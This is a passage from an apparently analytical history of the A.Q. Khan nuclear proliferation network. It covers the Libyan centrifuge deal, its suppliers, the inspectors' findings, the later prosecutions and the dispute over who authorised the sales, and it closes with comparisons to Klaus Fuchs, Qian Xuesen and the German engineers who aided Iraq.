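The order also included uranium hexafluoride gas. Libya had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough for nearly 300 weapons, but it had no plant that could turn the concentrate into the gas. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about 2 tonnes, which contained perhaps a quarter of the uranium needed for one weapon. The full 20 tonnes would have supplied the finished plant for only about three months.

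A separate part of the deal, Workshop 1001, was a set of machine tools for making centrifuge components in Libya. Albright and Hinderstein write that the network originally meant it to make spares and additional centrifuges. It could also have made any part that no contractor managed to make.

In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya received the weapon documents, which described the components of a bomb and how to make and assemble them. Someone had added handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Albright and Hinderstein infer that the note-takers worked for A.Q. Khan, because they had also written disparaging remarks about Munir Khan's rival programme. The warhead was too big for Libya's Scud missiles, but an aircraft could have dropped it.

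### The network at its largest

By this time the network had suppliers or intermediaries in 13 countries, according to the IAEA. Fitzpatrick calls it a "globalized supply chain" and considers the Libyan sale almost entirely private business, unlike Khan's purchases for Pakistan.

Much of what is known about the individuals comes from B.S.A. Tahir, whose statements appear in the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Tahir was himself under suspicion when he described what the others had done. The police also had a possible reason to be lenient with the Malaysian factory, because the prime minister's son had a stake in the company (Taipei Times, 2008). No court had tested the allegations when the police published them.

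Tahir, who ran a family computer business in Dubai, placed orders with manufacturers and arranged for goods to travel through Dubai to Libya. He had met Khan after taking over the firm in 1985, when he won contracts to sell air conditioning equipment to KRL. He went with Khan to meetings in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai with Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, the head of the Libyan programme. Tahir denied that the network had a head or a fixed hierarchy. The denial served his interests, but Fitzpatrick also describes a loose set of suppliers and intermediaries, some of whom started deals without Khan.

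Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam, had a permanent staff of about 30. It machined 14 types of aluminium component, which made up as much as 15% of the parts the network wanted for Libya. The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, then $3.4 million. Urs Tinner, a Swiss technician whom Tahir had recommended, worked there as a full-time consultant from April 2002. The police cleared SCOPE, which said that Tahir had misled it.

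**Motors and power supplies.** Workshops in Turkey assembled these from components made in Europe and elsewhere.

Tradefin Engineering in South Africa built the system for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off again. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he knew it was for an enrichment plant. Prosecutors also accused Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned another South African firm, Krisch Engineering. The two men exchanged text messages after Libya renounced its programme, and Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* quotes two of them: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" and "They fed us to the dogs." The "bird" was presumably the equipment. The network already had links with South Africa before the Libyan order. Fitzpatrick cites court documents about two members there who had obtained German equipment for Pakistan's plants.

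Tahir said that Friedrich Tinner, Urs's father and a mechanical engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, made some centrifuge components and had European companies make others. Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for the vacuum-equipment firm Leybold Heraeus, allegedly tried to buy pipes in South Africa for Workshop 1001. Tahir said Lerch failed to get them, although Libya had already paid.

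Tahir attributed the plans for Workshop 1001 to Peter Griffin, a British engineer who had supplied Khan for 25 years. He also said that Griffin provided a lathe and a furnace and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for courses on operating the lathe. Griffin has maintained that his shipments complied with the export controls in force at the time. Both accounts could be true, because those controls had many gaps.

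The later prosecutions had mixed results. Swiss prosecutors succeeded against three members of the Tinner family, but Malaysia detained Tahir in May 2004 under a law that allowed detention without trial (Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested*). Four years later, it was still unclear whether the investigators thought he was innocent.

### Which jobs needed an engineer

SCOPE's employees believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, and they didn't need to know the real purpose to do the work. Someone who understood the centrifuge had already divided it into components and drawn each one, so a competent machinist only had to follow the drawing. When the police showed photographs of the finished parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

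Even this simple work needed an experienced man in the factory. Urs Tinner imported and installed the machine tools and advised the staff on making the parts. According to SCOPE's records, the first of four shipments was in December 2002, eight months after his appointment. Tahir had earlier considered Griffin for the job and found him unsuitable, so he evidently thought the choice of person mattered. Tinner took his drawings back whenever the staff finished a component, and told them he was protecting trade secrets, so the factory would have struggled to repeat the order without him.

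Tinner did not need to know how to design a centrifuge. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, which draws on evidence from the Swiss prosecution, reports that his family gave Libya technical data and training but depended on extensive technical help from the Khan network. The IAEA concluded that Libya's centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated the manufacturing. KRL's knowledge thus reached a factory in Malaysia through Tinner, a consultant who may have understood only the parts he had to make.

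The gas-handling system was probably harder to order from a firm that did not know its purpose, because its maker had to make it work with the centrifuges as a single plant. Meyer's admission fits this explanation, though one case can't prove it.

The network's biggest difficulty was the steel rotor of the P-2. It had found a company near SCOPE to make aluminium rotors for Libya's P-1s, but steel ones were harder. Tradefin tried to make them and failed. In October 2004, a year after the network's exposure, the Institute for Science and International Security still did not know whether any workshop had a contract for them. KRL had made such rotors for years, but nobody seems to have successfully taught a contractor to make them. Rotor manufacture depends more on tacit knowledge than the manufacture of any other part, so it is not surprising that subcontracting failed there.

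Fitzpatrick writes that Libya had contracted Khan to assemble the centrifuges elsewhere, install them outside Tripoli and operate them. Libya was therefore trying to buy skilled labour as well as hardware, and Fitzpatrick notes that this arrangement would have kept it dependent on Khan's advice for many years. It is unclear who would have done the work. The people with experience of running thousands of centrifuges worked at KRL, so the network would have had to lend them to Libya or find others.

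The IAEA's May 2004 report lists courses for Libyan staff on several continents in skills such as welding, machining, quality control and gas handling. Libyan engineers also travelled to another African country, almost certainly South Africa, to study the complete gas-handling system. But Libya said nobody had given its people practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges.

### What inspectors found

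| Item | State when Libya gave up the programme |
|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 delivered assembled and most parts for 200 more; a few successful tests without uranium; three cascades begun, none finished |
| P-2 centrifuges | Two samples; large numbers of parts for the 10,000 on order, but no rotating parts |
| Gas-handling equipment for the P-2 plant | Built but never delivered |
| Uranium gas | About 2 tonnes of the 20 discussed |
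| Workshop 1001 | Precision machine tools delivered from late 2001 |
| Weapon documents | Received; no sign that anyone had worked on a weapon |

Inspectors found the P-2 parts in unopened boxes. The first large deliveries had arrived only in December 2002, and ships were still bringing more when Italian authorities seized one consignment in October 2003. Libya abandoned the project before it could have been finished, so the missing rotors alone do not prove that it would have failed.

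The older P-1s are better evidence of what Libya's staff could do. According to Libya, its staff had completed their first successful test of one by October 2000, more than three years after the first machines arrived. The IAEA's May 2004 report mentions two more successful tests, at high speed, in 2002. In late 2000 the staff began installing three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

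To fill all three cascades, the Libyans would have had to assemble at least 72 centrifuges themselves. They had a computer disk with a full set of P-1 drawings and manuals for assembly and testing, so they did not lack explicit knowledge. A shortage of parts might explain why they never finished the larger cascades, but it is a weaker explanation for the smallest, because the network had delivered enough assembled machines to fill it twice. Inexperience is the simplest explanation, though they may still have been missing other equipment or have lost interest in the P-1 after ordering the better machine.

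Some of the equipment carried traces of HEU. As in Iran, the IAEA accepted that the contamination had come from abroad and was not a sign that Libya was hiding successful enrichment.

In the 1980s, a Japanese company sold Libya a uranium conversion plant in modules, through an intermediary. The plant arrived without instructions for assembling or operating it, and most of it sat in storage until 1998. The Libyans put part of it together and tested it without uranium. Their scientists had asked in 1995 for equipment to make uranium hexafluoride, but the government never bought any.

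Libyan officials said that they had not checked whether the bomb design was credible. In 2004 the IAEA called this surprising, given how much effort Libya had put into enrichment. The officials also said that Libya had never had any other weapon documents and had received none in electronic form. The agency considered this practically impossible to prove or disprove. In 2008, after visiting the country's military workshops and institutes, the agency still had no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components.

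### Whether the plant would have worked

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the programme as initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the Libyan state was weak. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016, excerpted on the blog Isegoria), she argues more generally that dictators such as Muammar Gaddafi weaken formal institutions to protect their power, and then lack organisations that can plan, carry out and review a complicated technical project. Her explanation fits the unopened boxes and the conversion plant without instructions better than a shortage of money or designs would. It is also consistent with Kemp's view that Libya failed at running a research and development programme.

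The officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed disagreed about how much Libya had given up. Some said there had not been much of a programme. Matuq and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that Libya had been five years from a nuclear weapon. She considers this estimate clearly unrealistic, though the leadership may have believed it. Both men had reasons to exaggerate, since Matuq had run the programme and Saif al-Islam had helped negotiate its surrender.

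But Albright and Hinderstein, who had no such motive, thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years and then produced significant amounts of HEU. They assumed that the network would stay in business and keep helping. This explains much of their disagreement with Braut-Hegghammer, who is judging what the Libyan state itself could do.

Five years still seems too short. The network had to find someone who could make 10,000 steel rotors, many times more gas than it had delivered, and experienced staff to run the plant. Libya could do little about these problems except pay. If Khan had persuaded enough of KRL's engineers to work in Tripoli, a smaller plant might have been running by the early 2010s. With only the hardware and the disks, Libya's technicians had not completed a cascade of nine machines in nearly five years.

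## Exposure, trials and the question of who authorised the sales, since 2003

The network collapsed in the second half of 2003, so Libya never found out whether its plant would work. The CIA had informants among the suppliers, Iran told inspectors where its machines had come from, and in December Libya gave up its programme and opened its files.

### Informants among the suppliers

German intelligence had a source several years earlier. In 1998 a court convicted Ernst Piffl, a German businessman, of exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan, and at the end of his trial he let slip that he had begun helping the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Khan nevertheless kept ordering from Piffl's firm until 2001, according to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007). From the letters between Khan and Piffl, the BND learned of a consignment that Henk Slebos was to arrange, which turned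 out to contain ball bearings that matched the URENCO design. But Piffl's help concerned Pakistan's own purchases and apparently revealed little about the sales to other countries.

The Tinners, the Swiss family who supplied parts and expertise for the Libyan order, knew much more about those sales. Albright and Rietz attended the family's trial in 2012 and describe it in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. Friedrich Tinner told the court that he had made the first contact with the CIA himself and expected his sons to join in. On 18 June 2003, the family signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company.

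Press reports say that Friedrich's son Urs began working for the CIA in about 2000 or 2001. Urs became the resident consultant at the Malaysian factory in April 2002, so if the reports are right, the CIA could have had a source there from the start and let the factory make centrifuge parts for about a year and a half. If Friedrich's version is right instead, the agency acted within four months of signing the contract.

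The Tinners refused to tell the judges what they had given the Americans, and the United States gave the Swiss court no legal assistance, so nobody outside the two governments can say how much the family contributed. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear of what would happen if they refused. At the time, the family was also having trouble getting Tahir to pay them. Albright and Rietz still regard the recruitment as a success.

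### The BBC China and Libya's decision

American intelligence followed a consignment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai, where the network repacked it and loaded it onto the German-owned ship *BBC China*. In October 2003 authorities searched the ship in an Italian port and removed the parts, but they missed a crate. When the ship reached Libya, the Libyans reported the remaining parts to the United States and the IAEA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) describes the cargo as 1,000 centrifuges, but the Malaysian factory made only components.

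That month Iran told IAEA inspectors that its contaminated equipment had come from Pakistan and showed them the original drawings, according to Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012). A Pakistani official later said that Iranians had come to Islamabad that autumn to warn that they would have to admit getting help from individuals in a South Asian country.

On 19 December President Bush announced that Libya would disclose and dismantle its weapons programmes. Anthony Ruggiero and Andrea Stricker write in The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) that Gaddafi gave up the programme after he was "caught red-handed". Breivik and Toft describe the seizure as extra leverage in an effort already under way. Their account seems closer to the truth, because Libya also had something to gain from disarming. The remaining sanctions on Libya ended in 2004, according to SIPRI's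 *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*.

### Khan's confession and retraction

Pakistan's leaders had good reason to suspect Khan before the ship was caught. Soon after General Musharraf took power in 1999, the country's anti-corruption bureau found that Khan owned several expensive houses and held $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Musharraf avoided confronting Khan, who was a national hero. He let Khan's contract as head of KRL expire in March 2001 and gave him an adviser's title. Khan lost his laboratory but kept his contacts abroad, and work on the Libyan order continued.

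After the seizure, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf. By Powell's own account, he told Musharraf, "we are going public with this in a few weeks", and offered him the chance to act first. On 10 December 2003 a Pakistani newspaper reported that the ISI, the country's main intelligence service, had arrested senior KRL managers. That day Khan wrote his wife a letter blaming the generals.

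On 4 February 2004 Khan took all the blame in a statement he read in English on television, saying, "There was never, ever any kind of authority for these activities from the government." Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Neither the IAEA nor the United States could interview him. The IAEA submitted written questions, and Pakistani officials passed back what they said were his answers. Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees and prosecuted none of them.

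As Musharraf's power weakened, Khan began to speak again. In 2008 he said the confession had been forced and that he had only advised Iran and Libya on where to find nuclear technology. He also claimed that the military agency in charge of nuclear security had written the statement, and that he had refused to read it until someone added that he had acted in good faith.

Khan spent five years under house arrest, according to The Dispatch. C3S's *China as Nuclear Proliferator* reports that the Lahore High Court ordered the government to lift all restrictions on his movements inside Pakistan, but the government reimposed them with a new order. By early 2012 he was giving interviews and writing newspaper columns, though the government still limited his travel. He died on 10 October 2021 of complications from COVID-19.

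### The prosecutions

Breivik and Toft found that by early 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about 15 people. Albright and Rietz think the network had more than 50 key members. The table lists the main cases that either pair describes. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and weapons uses.

| Country | Person | Charge or allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner | Helping Libya's weapons programme, in breach of the War Matériel Act | Guilty pleas in 2012; two years suspended for Friedrich, 50 months for Urs and 41 for Marco, with no further time to serve |
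| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Having gas-handling equipment made for Libya | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
| Germany | Rainer Vollmerich | Falsifying end-user documents for exports to Pakistan | Just over seven years, in 2005 |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Working with Lerch on the Libyan plant | Terms of up to 18 years, but in practice five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |
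| South Africa | Johan Meyer | Making centrifuge parts for Libya | Six days in custody; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | Exporting dual-use goods to Pakistan | Four months and a large fine in 2005; he appealed |
| Japan | Four Mitutoyo executives | Illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia | Guilty pleas in 2006 |
| Turkey | Selim Alguadis and others | Supplying electrical equipment to Libya | No conviction by 2012 |
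| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | None | Four years' detention without charge |
| Britain | Peter and Paul Griffin | None | Investigation closed |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan | None | Pardon and house arrest |

The Swiss sentences in the table come from DW (2012). Albright and Rietz list Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, probably a misprint for 3.4, which is about 41 months.

Albright and Rietz's account of the Swiss trial is hard to reconcile with their claim that the verdict sends "a strong message of deterrence". The judges had evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and suspected that some of the money was still hidden. Friedrich, whom the judges considered the ringleader, had spent five months in custody. The court complained that the agreed penalties were only 20% of the maximum, but accepted them because a full trial might have collapsed and let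 all three men go free.

Prosecutors often had incomplete evidence. By 2007, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa had not answered German requests for help. A technician might also have broken no law in the country where he worked. Malaysian police said their country had no obligation even to enquire into exports of items with only nuclear uses.

### The Swiss files and the digital designs

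A full trial of the Tinners might have collapsed because the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence. Swiss law prohibited the family's work for the CIA, but in 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, cancelled an investigation into it and secretly ordered officials to destroy the case files. They destroyed about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes, from more than 80 computer drives.

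The council said it destroyed the files to stop sensitive weapons information from spreading, which was a real concern because they included designs for nuclear warheads. But the Arms Control Association notes that a Swiss parliamentary report in 2009 described American pressure to destroy the files, and Albright and Rietz write that the council hoped the case would collapse. The council could have acted for both reasons. If it had been worried only about the warhead designs, it could have destroyed those and kept the invoices.

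The order failed because there were too many copies. Some turned up in Swiss archives that officials had overlooked, and foreign governments and the IAEA held others. Prosecutors used them to rebuild the case. According to Swissinfo, once the judgments were final, Switzerland destroyed its remaining copies in the presence of IAEA representatives, except for a few documents on enrichment that the agency had asked to keep.

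Nobody can do the same for copies that members of the network kept. In 2008 the IAEA reported that "much of the sensitive information coming from the network existed in electronic form", including material on weapon design. The Los Angeles Times (2008) pointed out that people could e-mail it or carry it on memory sticks. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* says American and UN officials had confirmed finding blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Swiss businessmen linked to Khan. Albright and Rietz want both governments to keep watching the Tinners, who they say are suspected of still having secret designs.

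Centrifuge drawings on a disk are less useful than people fear. Libya had a full set for the P-1 but never enriched uranium. A bomb design is a greater worry if a country already has highly enriched uranium, because it would help with the remaining work of building a weapon.

### Pakistan's account of a rogue scientist

Khan had the support of a state laboratory and may have been acting on orders, though he is the standard example of what a single engineer can do.

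Musharraf denied that his government was involved. In January 2004 he said that the nuclear scientists had "moved around with full autonomy in a secretive manner" and that the programme could not have succeeded otherwise. Christopher Clary defended much the same view in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School. Dawn quotes his argument that for Pakistan the dangers of such sales were "too great, the benefits too small".

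Khan had the means to act without permission. He could spend KRL's money as he chose and use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect KRL's imports or exports. He also seems to have profited, since he owned a hotel in Mali and a villa on the Caspian coast of Iran as well as his houses in Pakistan. The Libyan deal provides a more specific sign that he was hiding something from his own government. Albright told Playboy that Khan had to have Libya's 10,000 centrifuges made abroad because people would have noticed if KRL's workshops had made them.

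The official account is weak because the army guarded KRL. Paul Leventhal, founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it "borders on the incredible" that the military leadership did not know. In November 2000 KRL had a stand with brochures for nuclear products at an arms exhibition in Karachi, and staff told a reporter from Jane's, the defence publisher, that the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence later said the brochures were fakes. Breivik and Toft find this unconvincing because the government had itself advertised nuclear equipment for export.

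Even if the official account is right, the case is weak evidence about ordinary engineers who leave with drawings. Khan sold what a state had spent more than a decade developing, and he could do so because he ran the laboratory and nobody audited it. The lesson would be that states need to supervise the heads of secret programmes.

### Khan's letter to his wife

Khan's letter of 10 December 2003, *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, differs from his confession. He tells his wife to give his story to the press and warns that the government might try to "get rid of" him. He says that a General Imtiaz asked him and a colleague to give Iran drawings, some components and the names of suppliers, "probably with the blessings" of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister, and General Aslam Beg. On North Korea, he writes that General Karamat took $3 million through him and asked him to hand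 over drawings and machines.

He wrote in private, before he was arrested, but he meant the contents for journalists, so the letter was a defence prepared in advance.

The dates fit Khan's account better for North Korea than for Iran. Karamat, who denies taking a bribe, was army chief from 1996 to 1998, and the first suspected transfers were in about 1997. Iran received its first drawings in 1987, but Beg did not become army chief until 1988, and Bhutto first took office that December. Bhutto was prime minister again when the 1994 and 1996 shipments were made, but Beg had retired by then. None of the deliveries that Iran has declared falls in a period when both were in office. Beg might have approved a delivery from a lower post, or Khan might have been writing about one that Iran has not declared. Khan may also have simply chosen two plausible names.

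Some of the evidence against Beg comes from people other than Khan. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, says Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support was inadequate. Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador, says Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Tehran to exchange nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. Beg calls Rowen's story a lie. He has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but says Khan assured him they were outdated. At the least, an army chief knew about a sale and seems to have done nothing to stop it. Bhutto said her policy was not to export nuclear technology, and during her first term Beg refused her access to KRL.

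A note in the letter's margin says that the items for Iran went through a Dr Niazi, a confidant of the Bhutto family, and adds, "Must have got money for it ($1 million)." Playboy takes this as Khan's admission that he was paid. But the sentence has no subject and follows Niazi's name, so Khan may well have meant that Niazi was paid.

Khan says least about his biggest deal, the centrifuge order from Libya. The only sales to Libya he describes are of conventional weapons. He then mentions Libya in a general complaint about the "dirty" things that unnamed people "got done by me". He wrote this nine days before Libya's renunciation, and may have hoped that the centrifuge order would stay secret.

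In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the nuclear proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis tests Khan's reliability against a claim in a longer statement that became public with the letter. Khan claimed that North Korea had received 200 kg of plutonium from the Russians in the mid-1950s. That would have been about two-thirds of what the Soviet Union had available from its 1955 production, and historians who worked in Soviet archives have found no hint of such a transfer. Khan said a North Korean official had told him this, but it suited him to believe it because it meant that North Korea had the bomb before he arrived. Lewis suspects that Khan would have said almost anything to avoid responsibility.

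If the letter is true, though, Khan was carrying out a policy, and the generals could have sent someone else from KRL in his place. Stopping him at an airport would have achieved little, and foreign governments would have needed to change the minds of Pakistan's army chiefs.

### Different answers for different customers

David Albright thinks the answer to who authorised the sales depends on the customer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Parsing the Hype* (2010) reports his view that the transfers to North Korea had some higher-level support, while the Libyan sale and most of the Iranian ones did not. Two years later, he and Rietz gave a slightly different account of North Korea, writing that Khan had "exceeded government sanction" there. Fitzpatrick, who edited a 2007 report on the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, also treats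 the Libyan sale as almost entirely private. Hassan Abbas, in Quartz's *For Islam and against America*, finds that motives and participants differed even between stages of the same country's deals.

This view fits the evidence best. Military staff went with Khan to North Korea, and the trade ran alongside an official missile programme. The Libyan order went through Dubai and Malaysia and continued after Khan lost his laboratory. Iran is the hardest case, because Beg knew something and the dates in Khan's letter are inconsistent. Official support for the North Korean trade did not rule out private gain. After American officials raised suspicions in 2000, a Pakistani investigation found large sums in the personal accounts of several KRL scientists. The government did not deny that the money might have come from North Korea, but insisted that the scientists had acted as individuals.

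If Albright is right, the "single engineer" reading applies mainly to Libya, where Khan needed dozens of partners and still had not delivered a working plant when the network collapsed. North Korea, where he had the most official help, apparently received complete machines and coaching, and now has several plants. Iran does not fit the pattern of more official help bringing better results, since it received little that the Pakistani state is known to have approved but eventually built the larger programme, mostly through the work of its own engineers.

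### Controls on goods and controls on people

Most of the international response concerned goods. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), countries cooperate to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying banned weapons or related technology. President Bush announced the initiative on 31 May 2003, more than four months before the seizure of the *BBC China*. The Dispatch nevertheless presents it as a response to the Khan revelations. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the seizure as an operation under the initiative, which Bush proposed expanding in February 2004. Albright calls such searches a last line of defence. They also cannot stop an engineer who travels without carrying anything illegal.

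Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004, obliges every state to adopt controls against nuclear trafficking. It applies to individuals as well as companies, and it covers technology as well as equipment, so a country can use it as the basis for a law against passing on drawings. Whether such a law also covers advice given in person depends on how the country defines technology. The resolution doesn't restrict where an engineer may travel or work. It is also aimed at people acting without a state's lawful authority, so it wouldn't cover Khan's part in any sale that his government had approved.

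The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, adopted "catch-all" controls on goods that fall just short of the listed specifications. The Khan network had often exploited that gap. By 2011 the group had agreed on criteria for supplying enrichment technology. But many countries still lack the laws to enforce such rules. In an index for 2021–22 cited by the Dispatch, the Institute for Science and International Security found adequate export control legislation in only 76 countries.

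When Pakistan arrested Khan, it banned all scientists in its weapons programme from leaving the country. The official reason was to keep them available for questioning, though Breivik and Toft mention speculation that the government wanted to keep them away from foreign investigators and journalists. A travel ban considerably restricts scientists' freedom. It prevents them from going to work beside a customer's engineers, but does not stop them from sending files.

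From 28 September to 9 October 2026, at Pakistan's invitation, a seven-member IAEA team reviewed how well the country protects nuclear material and facilities. It was the first such mission to Pakistan since the IAEA's review programme began in 1995. The team described a "robust nuclear security regime" that was properly implemented at the facility it visited, according to Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026). That facility was the decommissioning project at Pakistan's first nuclear power station in Karachi, which shut down in 2021. The team also recommended improvements, but the IAEA did not publish them, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026).

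NDTV reports that the team did not inspect any nuclear weapons facilities. Missions of this kind examine a country's defences against unauthorised access, theft and sabotage. Khan, however, was authorised to be inside KRL, and customs did not open its goods when they left the country.

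## Other engineers who carried weapons know-how, 1940s–2000s

Khan had the backing of a state laboratory for most of his career as a seller. Other people took weapons knowledge across borders with much less support, and some understood their subject better than he did.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic bomb project in 1941. He worked first on the theory of gaseous diffusion. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and joined the theoretical division. He therefore knew many of the plutonium bomb's features and the reasons for them.

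Klaus Fuchs began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941, and in 1945 he gave a courier a written description of the plutonium bomb. He did not go to the Soviet Union to help build it. Carrigan classes what Soviet spies took from the United States as explicit knowledge, which fits Fuchs's reports. The physicists in Moscow who received such reports had to check them by calculation and experiment, partly because their superiors feared that the Americans had planted false information.

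The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians generally think that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. Soviet physicists had designed a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their government wanted a design that had already worked. The programme's pace was also limited by its supply of uranium, which Fuchs's information could not increase.

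American codebreakers reading wartime Soviet cables eventually identified Klaus Fuchs as a spy. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He served nine, moved to East Germany and went back to nuclear research.

### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen left China for the United States in 1935 and became one of the country's leading rocket theorists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question its rocket engineers. In 1950 officials accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, customs officers seized his papers. The government kept him in the country until 1955, apparently so that his knowledge would go out of date.

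Qian therefore took mostly knowledge to China. He understood the theory of rocket flight and had experience of how a large research organisation works. In 1956 the Chinese government put him in charge of its first missile research institute.

Qian's effect is harder to measure in years than Fuchs's, because the Soviet Union was helping China at the same time. China's first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Soviet advisers had supplied drawings and training for it, but they left that year. The first missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves failed in 1962 and succeeded in 1964. Qian's main contribution was probably to train and organise the people who carried on without the advisers. He died in 2009, a national hero in China as Khan was in Pakistan.

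### The MAN engineers in Iraq

The closest parallel to Khan is the case of three Germans who sold centrifuge technology to Iraq between 1988 and 1990. All had worked for MAN, a Munich engineering company that made centrifuges for URENCO's German partner. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a three-part history on exportcontrols.info, is the fullest account. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) based it on court evidence and interviews with both sides.

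Walter Busse had run steel rotor production at MAN, where Zippe had recruited him in the late 1960s. Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist, had directed the company's first separation laboratory until 1972. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a technician, had developed and assembled carbon-fibre rotors. Between them they had designed, built and tested complete centrifuges, whereas Khan had worked mainly on the metallurgy of parts.

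All three wanted money, and two also had a grievance. Busse had retired, but a former colleague said he needed consulting work to stop his son from losing his house. Stemmler thought MAN had underpaid him for his discoveries. Schaab had left the company in 1982, complaining that his superiors had kept his name off valuable patents.

#### What they carried

Busse went to Baghdad first, in the spring of 1988, through H+H Metalform, a German machinery firm that Iraq half owned. In August he returned with Stemmler, who brought a bag with a stack of centrifuge papers 20 to 30 centimetres thick. Dietrich Hinze, the firm's co-owner, asked Stemmler whether this wasn't dangerous for him. Stemmler replied that the documents were his know-how, adding, "I can do with my know-how what I want to do."

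The papers included assembly drawings of the G-1 and G-2, the German centrifuges whose documents Khan had translated at Almelo in 1974. Stemmler kept supplying documents after the visit. He also recruited Schaab, who sold the Iraqis drawings of a much more advanced URENCO centrifuge for 100,000 marks in a Vienna hotel in the autumn of 1989. The two men supplied more than 150 classified reports and drawings, according to exportcontrols.info. Schaab's firm also delivered testing equipment and 38 rotors.

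#### Who received it

Iraq had started its centrifuge programme in 1987 under the engineer Mahdi Obeidi. His team was using published descriptions to try to build the old type of centrifuge that Beams had developed in Virginia, and it worked badly. But the effort had taught them enough to understand what Stemmler brought. Senior members of the team later said that without this experience the German designs "might have looked strange".

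The Germans also filled a gap in Iraq's workforce. Schaab thought Iraq had knowledgeable scientists, many with foreign degrees, but few people who could turn a design into steps for a machinist. He could do both that job and the machinist's, and Obeidi called him "very good with his hands".

#### What it changed

Within months of Stemmler's first visit, Iraq decided to build a factory that would make 1,000 centrifuges a year, and later 4,000. As in Pakistan, the managers ordered equipment before they had a working prototype.

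The Iraqis rated Stemmler's documents as his most important contribution. They also valued talking with him, and found that even his wrong or incomplete answers helped them analyse a problem. The Munich court that later tried Schaab, however, held that the drawings he sold had considerable technical value but did not contain enough knowledge to develop and make a centrifuge.

The difficulty of making rotors supports the court's view. H+H agreed to make about 50 steel rotors for the Iraqi prototypes, with Busse as its adviser, but by the summer of 1989 it still could not produce them to the required standard. Busse had faced the same problem when he started at MAN, where the staff kept the first good tube as a prized object. Although he had solved it there, he could not quickly solve it again at H+H. The Khan network later failed to find a contractor to make the same kind of part for Libya.

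Iraq therefore turned to carbon fibre as well, because Schaab could make those rotors himself. In April 1990 he spent three evenings in a laboratory near Baghdad, where he and the Iraqis assembled a rotor and tried to run it. The rotor reached about half the intended speed, and the shutdown damaged it.

By January 1991, when American-led forces began bombing Iraq, Iraqi engineers had run single centrifuges for many months. According to exportcontrols.info, inspectors believed the engineers were close to being able to build and operate a centrifuge with confidence. Iraq had no working cascade and had produced no significant amount of enriched uranium.

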